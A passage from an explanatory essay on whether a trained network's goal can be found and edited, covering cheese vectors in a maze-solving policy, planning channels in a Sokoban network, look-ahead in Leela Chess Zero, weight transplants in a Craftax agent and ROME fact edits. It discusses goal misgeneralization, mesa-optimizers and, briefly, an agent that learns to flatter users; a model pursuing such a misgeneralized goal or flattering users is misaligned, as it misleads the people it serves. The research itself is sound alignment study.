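That is probably right, but the edits were also cruder than the activations real cheese produces, which may explain some of the gap. A 16×16 grid does not line up neatly with a 25×25 maze, and real cheese produces a pattern of activations instead of one high value. But the researchers had removed the cheese from the mazes for these measurements, which probably made the edits look more effective. With cheese in the maze, any pathway the researchers had missed would still have directed the mouse to it.

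### Redundant copies and overlapping directions

The network therefore presents a different obstacle from superposition, since even an edit that disturbs nothing else can fail because of the unedited copies. In the program that followed the majority of its twelve cells, an edit changed the destination only once it covered seven of them. In the maze network, editing more channels seems to strengthen the pull gradually.

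The study provides little evidence about whether superposition would prevent such an edit. The cheese's location was visible in the activations of 11 separate channels, and changing a single activation was enough to move it, so the researchers didn't first have to separate the target from thousands of overlapping features. But they searched by eye, which finds only the channels that are easy to read. The pathways they missed may be harder to find because they share their channels with other features, and the study can't settle whether they do.

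Redundancy is easier to deal with if researchers can find all the copies. They don't have to know the locations in advance, because they can move the cheese in the picture to see how well a complete edit could work. They would have no such comparison for a target like "what the user intends".

### Why distant squares were harder to reach

The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and the edits worked best for squares near its route to the top-right corner. With seven of the channels edited, the average path probability fell from about 0.9 on that route to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it. Some of this difference existed before the edit because the mouse tends to follow that route anyway, so the researchers also divided each probability by the unedited network's. The edit raised the probability at every distance, but not by enough to make distant squares easy to reach.

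The most likely reason is that the edits left the pull towards the top-right corner in place. To reach a square far from the usual route, the mouse has to turn away from that corner, and cheese far from the corner attracts it only weakly. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. So even a perfect edit to every copy of the cheese's location would only make the mouse behave as if the cheese were at the chosen square, and the mouse often doesn't go to the cheese.

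### Trying to change the pull of the corner

Mini and colleagues also edited all 32,768 activations at once. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square each time, and called the difference between the activations the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector at every step as the mouse moved through the maze. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector had no effect.

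In some mazes, subtracting the vector had exactly the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture, though in a few it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. These results suggest that the vector mainly represents "there is cheese here". That would help explain why adding it does little, since the network has already detected the cheese.

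The researchers made a second vector for the top-right corner. In many mazes no path reaches the extreme top right, and Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly attracted there when one did. The vector was the activations for a maze with such a path minus those for the same maze without it. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, and this worked together with subtracting the cheese vector. Subtracting the corner vector did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

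Turner, who supervised the project and described this vector in a March 2023 post, found that it often worked in other mazes too. However, a vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one. The network sees small mazes with padding around them, so the vector may partly represent a position in the picture instead of the top-right corner of the maze. Turner could not explain why subtracting the vector failed.

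The edits that would have helped with alignment were the ones that failed. The designers wanted the mouse to seek the cheese, and seeking the corner was a mistake. The researchers could make the mouse ignore the cheese or seek the corner more strongly, but they could not make it seek the cheese more strongly or stop seeking the corner. They also found no channels that represent the corner as a goal in the way that channel 55 represents the cheese's location, and moving one goal is less useful if a competing goal stays in place.

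Turner repeated the cheese-vector test on the other networks that Di Langosco et al. had trained, which differed in the size of the region where the cheese appeared during training. Before seeing the results, he gave an 80% probability that the method would clearly work on at least 7 of the other 14. It worked on every network that ever goes out of its way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the one trained with a 2×2 region. The effect was therefore not limited to one network. But he judged success by looking at maps of the mouse's preferred moves, and all the networks had the same architecture and much the same training.

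### Later attempts to explain the corner goal

An independent follow-up from July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, looked at the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose an action. It compared two mazes that differed by one wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse had to go up in the first maze and right in the second. The activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. High totals in this channel make the mouse go up.

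The follow-up then tested the channel at decision squares where its total was above 30. When the cheese was in the training region, the cheese was almost always upwards from the decision square. When the cheese was elsewhere, it was upwards in only 39% of mazes, and the corner was upwards in the other 61%. The mouse went up in 95% of these mazes. So the final layers were still using the channel as they had in training, but its activations now often reflected the direction of the corner.

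Setting channel 121 to zero helped when going up was usually a mistake. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found it 52% of the time instead of 40%. But the edit did not remove the corner goal. The channel also makes the mouse go up when that leads to the cheese, and in 3.5% of the mazes the edited mouse missed cheese that the original had found. By this point, the network has turned its attraction to the cheese and to the corner into preferences for moving in particular directions, so researchers can no longer edit one without the other. Information is also spread widely in this layer. Setting 16 important channels to zero greatly changed the network's preferences in one maze, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

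Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the same family of networks with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the output. When they put the cheese in the bottom left, the map highlighted the top-right region much more strongly than the cheese. To test whether the top-right corner was a subgoal on the way to the cheese, they started the mouse there. The network gave less than 10% probability to the move that led to the cheese, which counts against the subgoal idea, though they tested it in only one maze.

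They also found no channel that responded only to the cheese in an early layer of the network's second block, which seems to conflict with Mini and colleagues' findings. The cheese's location may become easy to detect only slightly later in the network. In empty mazes, a linear probe can detect cheese from a single activation in the layer that Mini and colleagues edited, but needs more than 50 activations in the layer before it.

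The July 2023 follow-up speculates that the corner goal survived because the network learned to go to the corner before it learned to look for cheese, and training stopped before the old goal had disappeared. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide indirect support. They trained 96 agents to seek one kind of object in a maze and then another, such as a red cross followed by a black ring. When offered pairs of objects, the agents still valued features of the first training object, even if the second shared none of them. If the two training objects did share a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second object's other feature much less.

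Brown and Young looked only at behaviour, so their results do not show where the old goals are stored. The results do suggest that an agent with a long training history may have several goals to find and edit. Training it on a new goal may add that goal without removing the old ones.

### A new goal or a false belief

In discussing channel 55, a commenter on the blog post asked whether Mini and colleagues had changed the mouse's goal or only its belief about where the cheese was. The commenter argued that moving the cheese should change the network's representation of the world, so a channel that tracks the cheese is at least as likely to represent a belief as a motivation. In terms of the route-finder, the edit may have moved the station on the map without changing the destination.

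The evidence mostly supports this reading. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese. The edited layer also comes too early in the network for much planning, because each convolutional layer passes information only a short distance. Halfway through the network, pixels in one corner of the picture can't yet affect activations on the far side. A positive activation at the cheese's location therefore can't depend on the position of a distant mouse or the route between them.

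One of the researchers replied that changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is should count as part of changing its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the calculation attracts the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese. He argued that any motivation will turn out to consist of simple operations that do not look like motivation on their own. Another member of the team added that different channels seem to encourage the mouse to seek cheese under slightly different conditions, so they may do more than record a location. For example, editing channel 42 has an effect only in certain parts of the maze.

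In this network the disagreement makes little practical difference, because the mouse uses the cheese's location for only one thing. Suppose instead that an agent had learned to seek cheese when hungry and avoid it when full. Moving the perceived cheese would send the agent toward the new location when hungry and away from it when full, which would show that the edit had changed a belief. To change the goal, researchers would have to make the agent seek something else, such as water, wherever the water was. None of the edits to the maze network did this.

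The commenter accepted that editing beliefs can redirect behaviour, but doubted that it would reliably control a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, it is hard to work out which false belief would make it, for example, put the red balls in the blue basket. The researcher agreed. Such an agent might also find no cheese where it expected some and correct its belief, whereas the maze network has no memory and receives the same edit at every step.

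## Plans spread across a network that plays Sokoban

The maze-solving mouse may reach its cheese without comparing routes, so edits to the mouse's network are weak evidence about whether anyone could retarget a search. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is a better test because it holds a plan for dozens of moves ahead, and researchers have worked out in some detail how it builds one. The plan is spread over many channels, but researchers can still read and change it.

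### The game and the DRC(3,3) network

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and open floor with some boxes and an equal number of marked squares. The player walks up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and wins once every box is on a marked square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level impossible to solve. Researchers usually call the marked squares "targets", which is a narrower use of the word than in "the target of a search".

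Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network, DRC(3,3), in 2019. DRC stands for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, and the numbers mean that it has three layers, each run three times before every move. It is convolutional, like the maze network, and each of its 96 channels is a grid of activations laid out like the level. It is also recurrent, which the maze network is not, so it carries activations over from one move to the next and can keep working on the same plan. Its designers gave it no search procedure and no model of what a push does. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a version with 1.29 million weights for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). It learned from two billion steps of play on levels with four boxes, earning 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a marked square, and losing 1 for taking a box off again and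 0.1 for every step.

Guez and colleagues suspected that the network planned, partly because it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute. When Taufeeque and colleagues held it at the opening position for six extra steps, its success rate rose by 4.7%. Without those steps, the network often walks in a circle at the start of a level, touching no boxes and losing 0.1 reward for each step. The extra steps removed about 75% of these circles. The network probably circles to gain computing time, because its plan also improves faster while it is circling than at other times.

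### The difference between a plan and a search

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. For them, as in Wentworth's simplest case, a search must choose between several plans, which may be incomplete. A network can therefore have a plan without a search. For example, a route-finder made of rules like "turn left at the church" could list its next ten turns before setting off. That list would be a plan, but the program would not have compared it with any others.

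This difference matters for retargeting because editing a plan changes only one journey. To change all the later journeys too, someone would have to edit whatever the search evaluates plans against.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They tested their own DRC(3,3) agent against each of these three conditions.

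### Reading and changing plans with probes

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square of a level, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. A probe that read only the 32 activations at one square of one layer did almost as well as a probe that also read the eight neighbouring squares, so the network apparently stores its plan for a square in the activations at that square.

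The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a marked square, often several at a time. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. Bush and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, though they describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

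They then tested whether the agent acts on these routes. They built 25 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long way to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting the levels expanded each set to 200. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the long route's first step where that route begins. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. When they used directions from untrained probes instead, the rates were 28% to 34% for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing.

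These levels were simple and hand-made. Taufeeque and colleagues had tried a similar edit in 2024 on thousands of positions from the hardest levels in DeepMind's collection. Their edit moved the activations along a probe's direction just far enough to raise its reading to a chosen value, and changed nothing if the reading was already that high. On average, the edit changed the direction of a push as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many failures came where the new push would have stranded a box against a wall. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions at each position, and counted a success if any worked without creating an obvious dead end. By this more generous measure, the edit succeeded in 82.5% of cases for pushes, but only 20.7% for the agent's own steps.

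### Reading the plan directly from the channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the probes were unnecessary. They inspected all 96 channels by eye and concluded that most have a plain meaning. In one channel, for example, high activation at a square means the agent will push a box down from there. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel at the next two.

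The researchers call such channels path channels and counted 59 of them. Twenty track the movement of boxes, ten track the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 channels include some for the next move, some that mark where things are, and 21 that they could not label.

Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term path channels cover steps from about ten to fifty ahead. The network needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then a short-term channel stores it.

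To check the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current picture and their other inputs. This removes a channel's memory without switching the channel off. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the share of medium-difficulty levels that the network solved by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also erased the memory of 37 path channels picked at random, which cut the share by 41.3%. The other channels' memory therefore helps the network solve levels, but a path channel's memory matters nearly four times as much.

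They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with the best-case scores of the 2024 probes:

| What the researchers edited | Success for box movement | Success for agent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Directions found by probes | 82.5% | 20.7% |
| Path channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |

The gain for boxes is within the margins of error, and the two studies appear to have used levels of different difficulty. The gain for the agent is much too large for either to explain. Taufeeque and colleagues believe the probes did worse because they gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Even 53.2% is probably an underestimate, since the agent's channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included positions where it was. Editing the channels that hold only the next move worked more than 98% of the time, but it doesn't change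 the planned route.

This plan is spread across dozens of channels in three layers and every square along the route, so no single unit contains it. People can still read it by eye and change it by hand.

The network's design explains much of why its plans can be read from individual channels. Because the layers are convolutional, a channel that represents "down" in one place represents it everywhere, apart from an offset of up to two squares that the researchers had to correct for. The network also has 96 channels and only 16 kinds of intention to represent (four directions, for boxes and for the agent, in the near and the more distant future), so it has little reason to store them in superposition. A language model has far more to represent and no spatial layout like the board's to organize it.

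### How the network builds a route

The kernels that update the network's memory are 3×3, so each computes a square's new activation from the old activations at that square and its eight neighbours. Suppose a box has to move right six times along a corridor. One set of kernels responds to the picture by activating the "right" channel at the box (square 1 of the route) and next to the marked square (square 6). A forward extension kernel then copies activation one square to the right, and a backward one copies it one square to the left. After one round, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active. After two, all six are active and the route is complete.

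These kernels encode part of the game's rules, namely that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. Other kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a route continues straight until something blocks it.

Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels, which stop routes from running through the obstacles. The same kernels that extend a route also pass negative values back along it when it reaches a dead end, erasing it from the tip. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a 20×20 level. The route grew backwards from the marked square, went straight on at a junction, turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative values then spread back towards the junction, and the alternative branch grew instead and reached the box.

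When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and tried to push the box through the wall. They repeated this intervention across 512 levels, in cases where part of a route had faded beside a negative value. It stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term channels, where negative values also serve other functions.

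One of those jobs is choosing between routes. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so the strongest suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes (down then right, or right then down), both were active at first. One had a slight advantage, which grew until the other route was eliminated within two steps. After the researchers set the kernels connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

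Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed much the same planning mechanisms. An automatic labelling method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the main network. All four had the extension kernels, and most of them clearly showed the inhibition between directions. The comparison did not repeat the ablations. In the main network, the inhibition had formed after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of its training. If designers have to start retargeting while the search is only partly formed, as Wentworth expected, they would have to start very early in a network like this.

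### A preference for short routes that nothing stores

The agent usually pushes a box by the shortest route, which its training rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign in the path channels that the network works out each route's length or cost, much as A* does, and picks the lowest. Activations in these channels do not get weaker as a route gets longer.

The network favors short routes because it completes them first. In the simplified corridor, it completes a route of 7 pushes after three rounds and one of 13 pushes after six. By the time the longer route is complete, the shorter one has usually suppressed it.

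The researchers tested this explanation on a level with a 13-push route and a 7-push route. They set the network's activations so that each route already lacked only its last two squares. The network chose the 13-push route, although the six extra pushes reduced its reward by 0.6. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The network favours the route closest to completion, which in ordinary play is nearly always the shortest.

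Suppose designers wanted the agent to ignore route length or to prefer long routes. In Stockfish's old scoring code, they could have changed the sign of a term. The Sokoban network has no such term, because its preference for short routes is a side effect of how fast activation spreads. Designers could slow the spread, but the network needs it to find any route at all. Changing the preference would therefore mean rebuilding part of the search. Retargeting in the strict sense, which leaves competence intact, may be impossible for this preference, even though researchers understand exactly where it comes from.

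### Scaling the kernels for larger levels

Understanding the kernels did allow one useful edit to the weights. The network trained only on 10×10 grids, and on much larger ones its routes fade before their two ends meet. If each square passed on 85% of its activation, for instance, less than 9% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise that 85% to 102%, so the route would no longer fade.

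Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2, and the agent solved a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end. Without the change, it had failed at 30×30. The last part of the network fits only the original grid size, so a small probe had to choose the moves. Their main text gives the factor for this level as 1.4, but their detailed account gives 1.2 and shows a network scaled by 1.4 stuck in a loop with chaotic activations. Too large a factor presumably makes wrong routes as hard to erase as right ones.

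The proposed mechanism doesn't fully predict which edit works best. It seems to imply scaling only the kernels of the path channels, but that helped less than scaling all the memory weights. The successful edit also improved the agent's search without changing its goal, whereas retargeting would change the goal and leave the search intact.

### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have shown that mesa-optimizers exist, at least among agents that act in an environment. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective.

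There is now fairly good evidence that the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it did not, because they found neither two plans present at once nor anything that gave a plan a value. The later study found both competing routes and the inhibition that selects between them. The network extends partial routes, erases the ones that fail and keeps the strongest, which fits the 2024 definition of search reasonably well.

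It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective. The later study offers the activations in the path channels as a candidate and compares them to a value function, because marked squares send out positive activation and obstacles send out negative. But these activations record how promising a particular push looks in a particular level. They are the result of an evaluation, like the number *f* that A* computes for each place, and must be recomputed for every level. The standard used in that evaluation lies partly in the kernels that start routes at marked squares, and the preference for short routes isn't represented anywhere. Taufeeque and colleagues also list behaviour they can't explain, such as how the network decides to switch from one box to another, and why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan for no good reason. They have found a learned search, but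 it is a mesa-optimizer only on a generous reading of "explicitly represented".

None of the successful interventions changed the agent's target. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so even a box pushed along a longer route had to end up on a marked square. In the 2024 experiments, once the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, which is what a working search should do when its target has not changed.

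The 2024 study came closest to editing a destination, using a probe for the next marked square the agent would fill. Editing along the probe's direction had the intended effect in 4.6% of cases on average, and 13.2% in the best case. These results don't prove that the choice of square is hard to edit, because the probe may have picked up correlated channels, as the probes for movement did.

The marked squares are in a different place in every level, so the search has to accept any position on the board, and anyone can supply a new one by changing the picture. Giving the agent a different kind of goal, such as grouping boxes together in the middle of the floor, would mean editing the network. One candidate for an edit is the set of kernels that start backward routes at marked squares, which could perhaps start them somewhere else instead. But the channels that mark locations and the signals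 that stop a route on arrival also depend on the marked squares, so an edit to the kernels alone might send boxes towards the new place without letting them stop there.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban networks are small, and researchers chose them partly because they seemed likely to plan. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, instead studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built to win games. Leela normally combines a network with an external search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied the network alone, a transformer with 109 million weights that processes a position once and assigns a probability to each legal move.

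The researchers used 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If the network simply recognised a promising pattern, h4 should be no more important than other squares. To test this, they used activation patching, copying in activations from a slightly altered position one square at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the right move, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability the network assigns to that move.

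In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive square unrelated to the change or these moves lowered them by 0.55. One component of a later layer often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Zeroing just one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control such transfers lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

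This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it, so it is evidence of a plan. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, and so did not test for search. Cruz (2025) has since reported in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position.

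Later work also showed that look-ahead does not always determine the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed each layer's activations straight to the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different one. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave much the same results on these puzzles as on solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead was still working. The winning move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quieter one.

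Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead in the last layers. When they edited the activations just before the final layer to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the edit added 519 solutions and lost 129. They have not identified the mechanism behind the preference, and they tested the edit on only one network. Training on these positions would not have taught the network to avoid the sacrifices, because Leela's external search, whose choices the network learns to imitate, puts 93.1% of its weight on the winning move.

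Wentworth's plan assumes that a system will act on the result of its search. In Leela, even if an edit gave the look-ahead a new target without damaging it, the last layers might still replace its move with one that is safe by ordinary chess standards.

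## Changing goals by editing weights

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a June 2025 post inspired by Wentworth's proposal, describes an attempt to redirect an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, and an agent earns reward the first time it completes each achievement in a series. Because Craftax has many kinds of goals, it is a better place to try swapping one goal for another than Sokoban, which has only one kind.

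The author trained a transformer with about 5 million weights for 1 billion steps on the game Craftax. The game seemed likely to encourage planning that could serve different goals, because it has no single final goal and many tasks depend on others. Making a pickaxe, for example, requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Skills in fighting, navigating and staying alive are also useful for many tasks.

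### Looking for the goal in the activations

Linear probes were first trained on the agent's activations to predict the next achievement it would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained only on the raw observation. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

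The author concluded that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The comparison between probes is weak evidence for this. If the agent is standing next to a tree and has no wood, anyone can guess what it will gather next, so a probe on the observation will do well whether or not the network represents "gather wood". The failure of steering is better evidence, though it rules out only the directions the author tried. All four predictions also concern things that change from moment to moment, so a constant preference would not show up in them.

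### Transplanting a small set of weights

The author had more success with the weights, using a method that needs a second agent with a different goal. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the original agent for 50 million steps on a new reward, with a heavy penalty on the total amount by which the weights change.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy the most-changed weights into the original agent and leave its other weights alone.

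If θᵢ is a weight in the original agent and φᵢ is the same weight after fine-tuning, the transplanted agent has

θᵢ + γᵢ(φᵢ − θᵢ),

where γᵢ is 1 for the weights that the author copies and 0 for the rest. Suppose that fine-tuning changes four weights from (0.2, −1.0, 0.7, 0.4) to (0.2, −0.1, 0.6, 0.4). Copying only the most-changed weight gives (0.2, −0.1, 0.7, 0.4).

The author did this for twelve rewards:

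| The agent earns reward only for | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| Killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons (four rewards) | Nothing, though weapons help |
| Making torches or arrows (two rewards) | Wood, and coal or stone, at a crafting table |
| Gathering wood | Nothing |
| Gathering stone | A wooden pickaxe |
| Gathering coal or iron (two rewards) | A stone pickaxe |
| Placing stone on water or lava (two rewards) | Stone, and a route to the water or lava |

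The author then measured the average return over 1,000 episodes for each reward. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original agent to do as well as the fully fine-tuned one. *Searching for Goals*, the author's project page, shows episodes in which 50,000 copied weights make the agent craft torches, build bridges across water or kill cows.

The sets of weights for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped considerably, as you would expect, since both tasks involve exploring and fighting. When the author repeated the fine-tuning with five different environment seeds, many of the same weights changed most each time, whereas five random sets of 25,000 weights would almost never have a single weight in common. Transplanting the weights for two goals together usually made the agent pursue both.

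The agreement between seeds is slightly less impressive than it looks, because all five runs started from the same agent, and the overlaps between different goals suggest that some weights change a lot whatever the new reward is.

### Why the author calls them reflexes

The author found separate sets of weights, each tied to a particular goal, rather than one search that could take any of the twelve goals. Fine-tuning on coal may only strengthen rules the agent already had, such as mining any coal it sees when it has the right pickaxe. The author therefore describes the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes" that are at least partly retargetable, but no retargetable long-term reasoning. The author considers it unresolved whether the weights evaluate actions against goals at all.

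This seems the most natural reading, but the rewards did not test it very hard. Ten of the twelve are for things the agent already earned reward for in ordinary play, and the other two are for things that help it get around. Even gathering iron takes a series of steps that the agent had reason to practise. A search would do better than reflexes on a goal that required familiar skills in an unfamiliar order, but none of the twelve clearly requires that.

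The method may also be unable to give the agent a goal unlike those it already has. The author suggests this could be less of a problem for agents built on language models, which may have learned about almost any goal from text. But an agent that knows about a goal may not have a set of reflexes that serve it.

### What a small edit reveals about storage

The transplanted weights could have changed the agent's behavior even if its original goal was stored elsewhere. Suppose an agent gives mining coal a score of 3 and attacking a cow a score of 1, and takes the action with the higher score. Adding 5 to the cow's score makes the agent hunt cows, but the preference for coal is still stored wherever it was before. The Craftax results measure how well the agent did on each new reward, so they do not show whether its old preferences were gone or just outweighed.

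The small number of weights also partly reflects how the author trained the second agent. The transplant method comes from *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, by Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Copying 0.01% of the fine-tuned weights (fewer than 8,500) into the original model recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. When they fine-tuned with AdamW, a common training algorithm, no such small set worked until they added a penalty on changes to the weights, like the one in the Craftax study. Training can evidently produce much the same behaviour whether it concentrates the change in a few weights or spreads it over many.

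Panigrahi and colleagues also tried keeping a chosen set of weights and setting the rest to zero. The model could not do the tasks even when they kept 90% of its weights. So the 8,500 weights contain a small adjustment that works only in a network that can already process language, not the whole skill of judging reviews.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the inference more directly on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, then made the model more truthful by editing them. Wang and Veitch first repeated those edits and found they worked much better on the 16 chosen heads than on random sets of 16.

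They then trained the best edit for each set of heads. The edit to the chosen heads was now about as good as one trained across the whole model, but edits to random heads were often just as good. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked equally well, though none of those five heads had done well in the probing. So a tiny edit can work almost perfectly and still provide little evidence of where the behaviour comes from. The equivalent test in Craftax would be to fine-tune only 50,000 random weights and see whether the agent learned to hunt cows just as well.

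An edit can change a network's target without containing any information about the new one. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied an agent that collects a blue, a green and a red key in order. In a maze without locks, it took the blue key 93% of the time. When the author added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it took the green key 94% of the time and still navigated well. Raising the layer's biases by 4.8 would make this edit permanent. According to the author, negative activations mark places the agent has yet to visit and fade as it collects keys, so raising all the activations imitates a later stage of the game, when the green key comes next. The author also warns that the edit may not use the agent's normal mechanism for choosing a target.

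### The cost of training on the new goal first

To transplant a goal, someone must already have trained an agent to pursue it. In Craftax this took 5% as many steps as the original training, and a reward for killing cows was easy to program. For "what the user intends", designers would need a reward that captures the user's intention, and even then the agent might learn to flatter users instead. The transplant would then copy the flattery, so this method brings back the inner alignment problem that Wentworth's proposal was meant to eliminate.

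Transplanting may still be better than using the fine-tuned agent directly. Panigrahi and colleagues found that their transplanted models had confidence levels that better matched their accuracy and often did better on unfamiliar data, perhaps because the weights left out had adapted to quirks of the training examples. A small set of changes is also easier to inspect than 5 million.

### Editing a fact with ROME

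Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a language model stores a fact and then rewrote it there. Their method, ROME, needs no second model. They used it on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, with facts such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle".

Researchers located facts using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle", and then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which places brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations in a middle layer, at the last part of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the layer's MLP, a block of neurons that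 processes each word separately.

ROME treats the second weight matrix in such a block, W, as a memory. When the model reads "Space Needle", the block's neurons produce a list of numbers *k*\*, called the key, and W turns it into a value, W*k*\*, that contributes to the answer. An automatic search finds a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while still treating the Space Needle as the same sort of thing. ROME then changes the matrix to

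W + (*v*\* − W*k*\*)(C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀC⁻¹*k*\*).

The matrix C records which keys occur in ordinary text. With the new matrix, the Space Needle's key produces *v*\*. The value for any other key *k* changes too, by the following fraction of the change to the Space Needle's:

*k*\*ᵀC⁻¹*k* / *k*\*ᵀC⁻¹*k*\*.

Suppose that keys have only two dimensions, and that the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower's is (0.6, 0.8). Without C, the edit would change the Eiffel Tower's value by 60% as much as the Space Needle's. If C accounts for both keys, this falls to 0. But adding a bridge with the key (0, 1) makes three keys in two dimensions. The edit with the smallest total squared effect on the other two then changes the Eiffel Tower's value by 37% as much as the Space Needle's, and the bridge's by 29% as much in the opposite direction. Superposition therefore causes side effects in weight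 edits for the same reason as in activation edits.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. They also checked whether the model still gave the right answers about similar subjects, such as other places in Seattle:

| | Prefers the false answer | Prefers it when the prompt is reworded | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
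| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

This was a large improvement on fine-tuning, but ROME had drawbacks that the table does not show. Human judges found the edited model's writing somewhat less fluent than that of a model fine-tuned with tight limits on changes to its weights. The edits also worked in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits.

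### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

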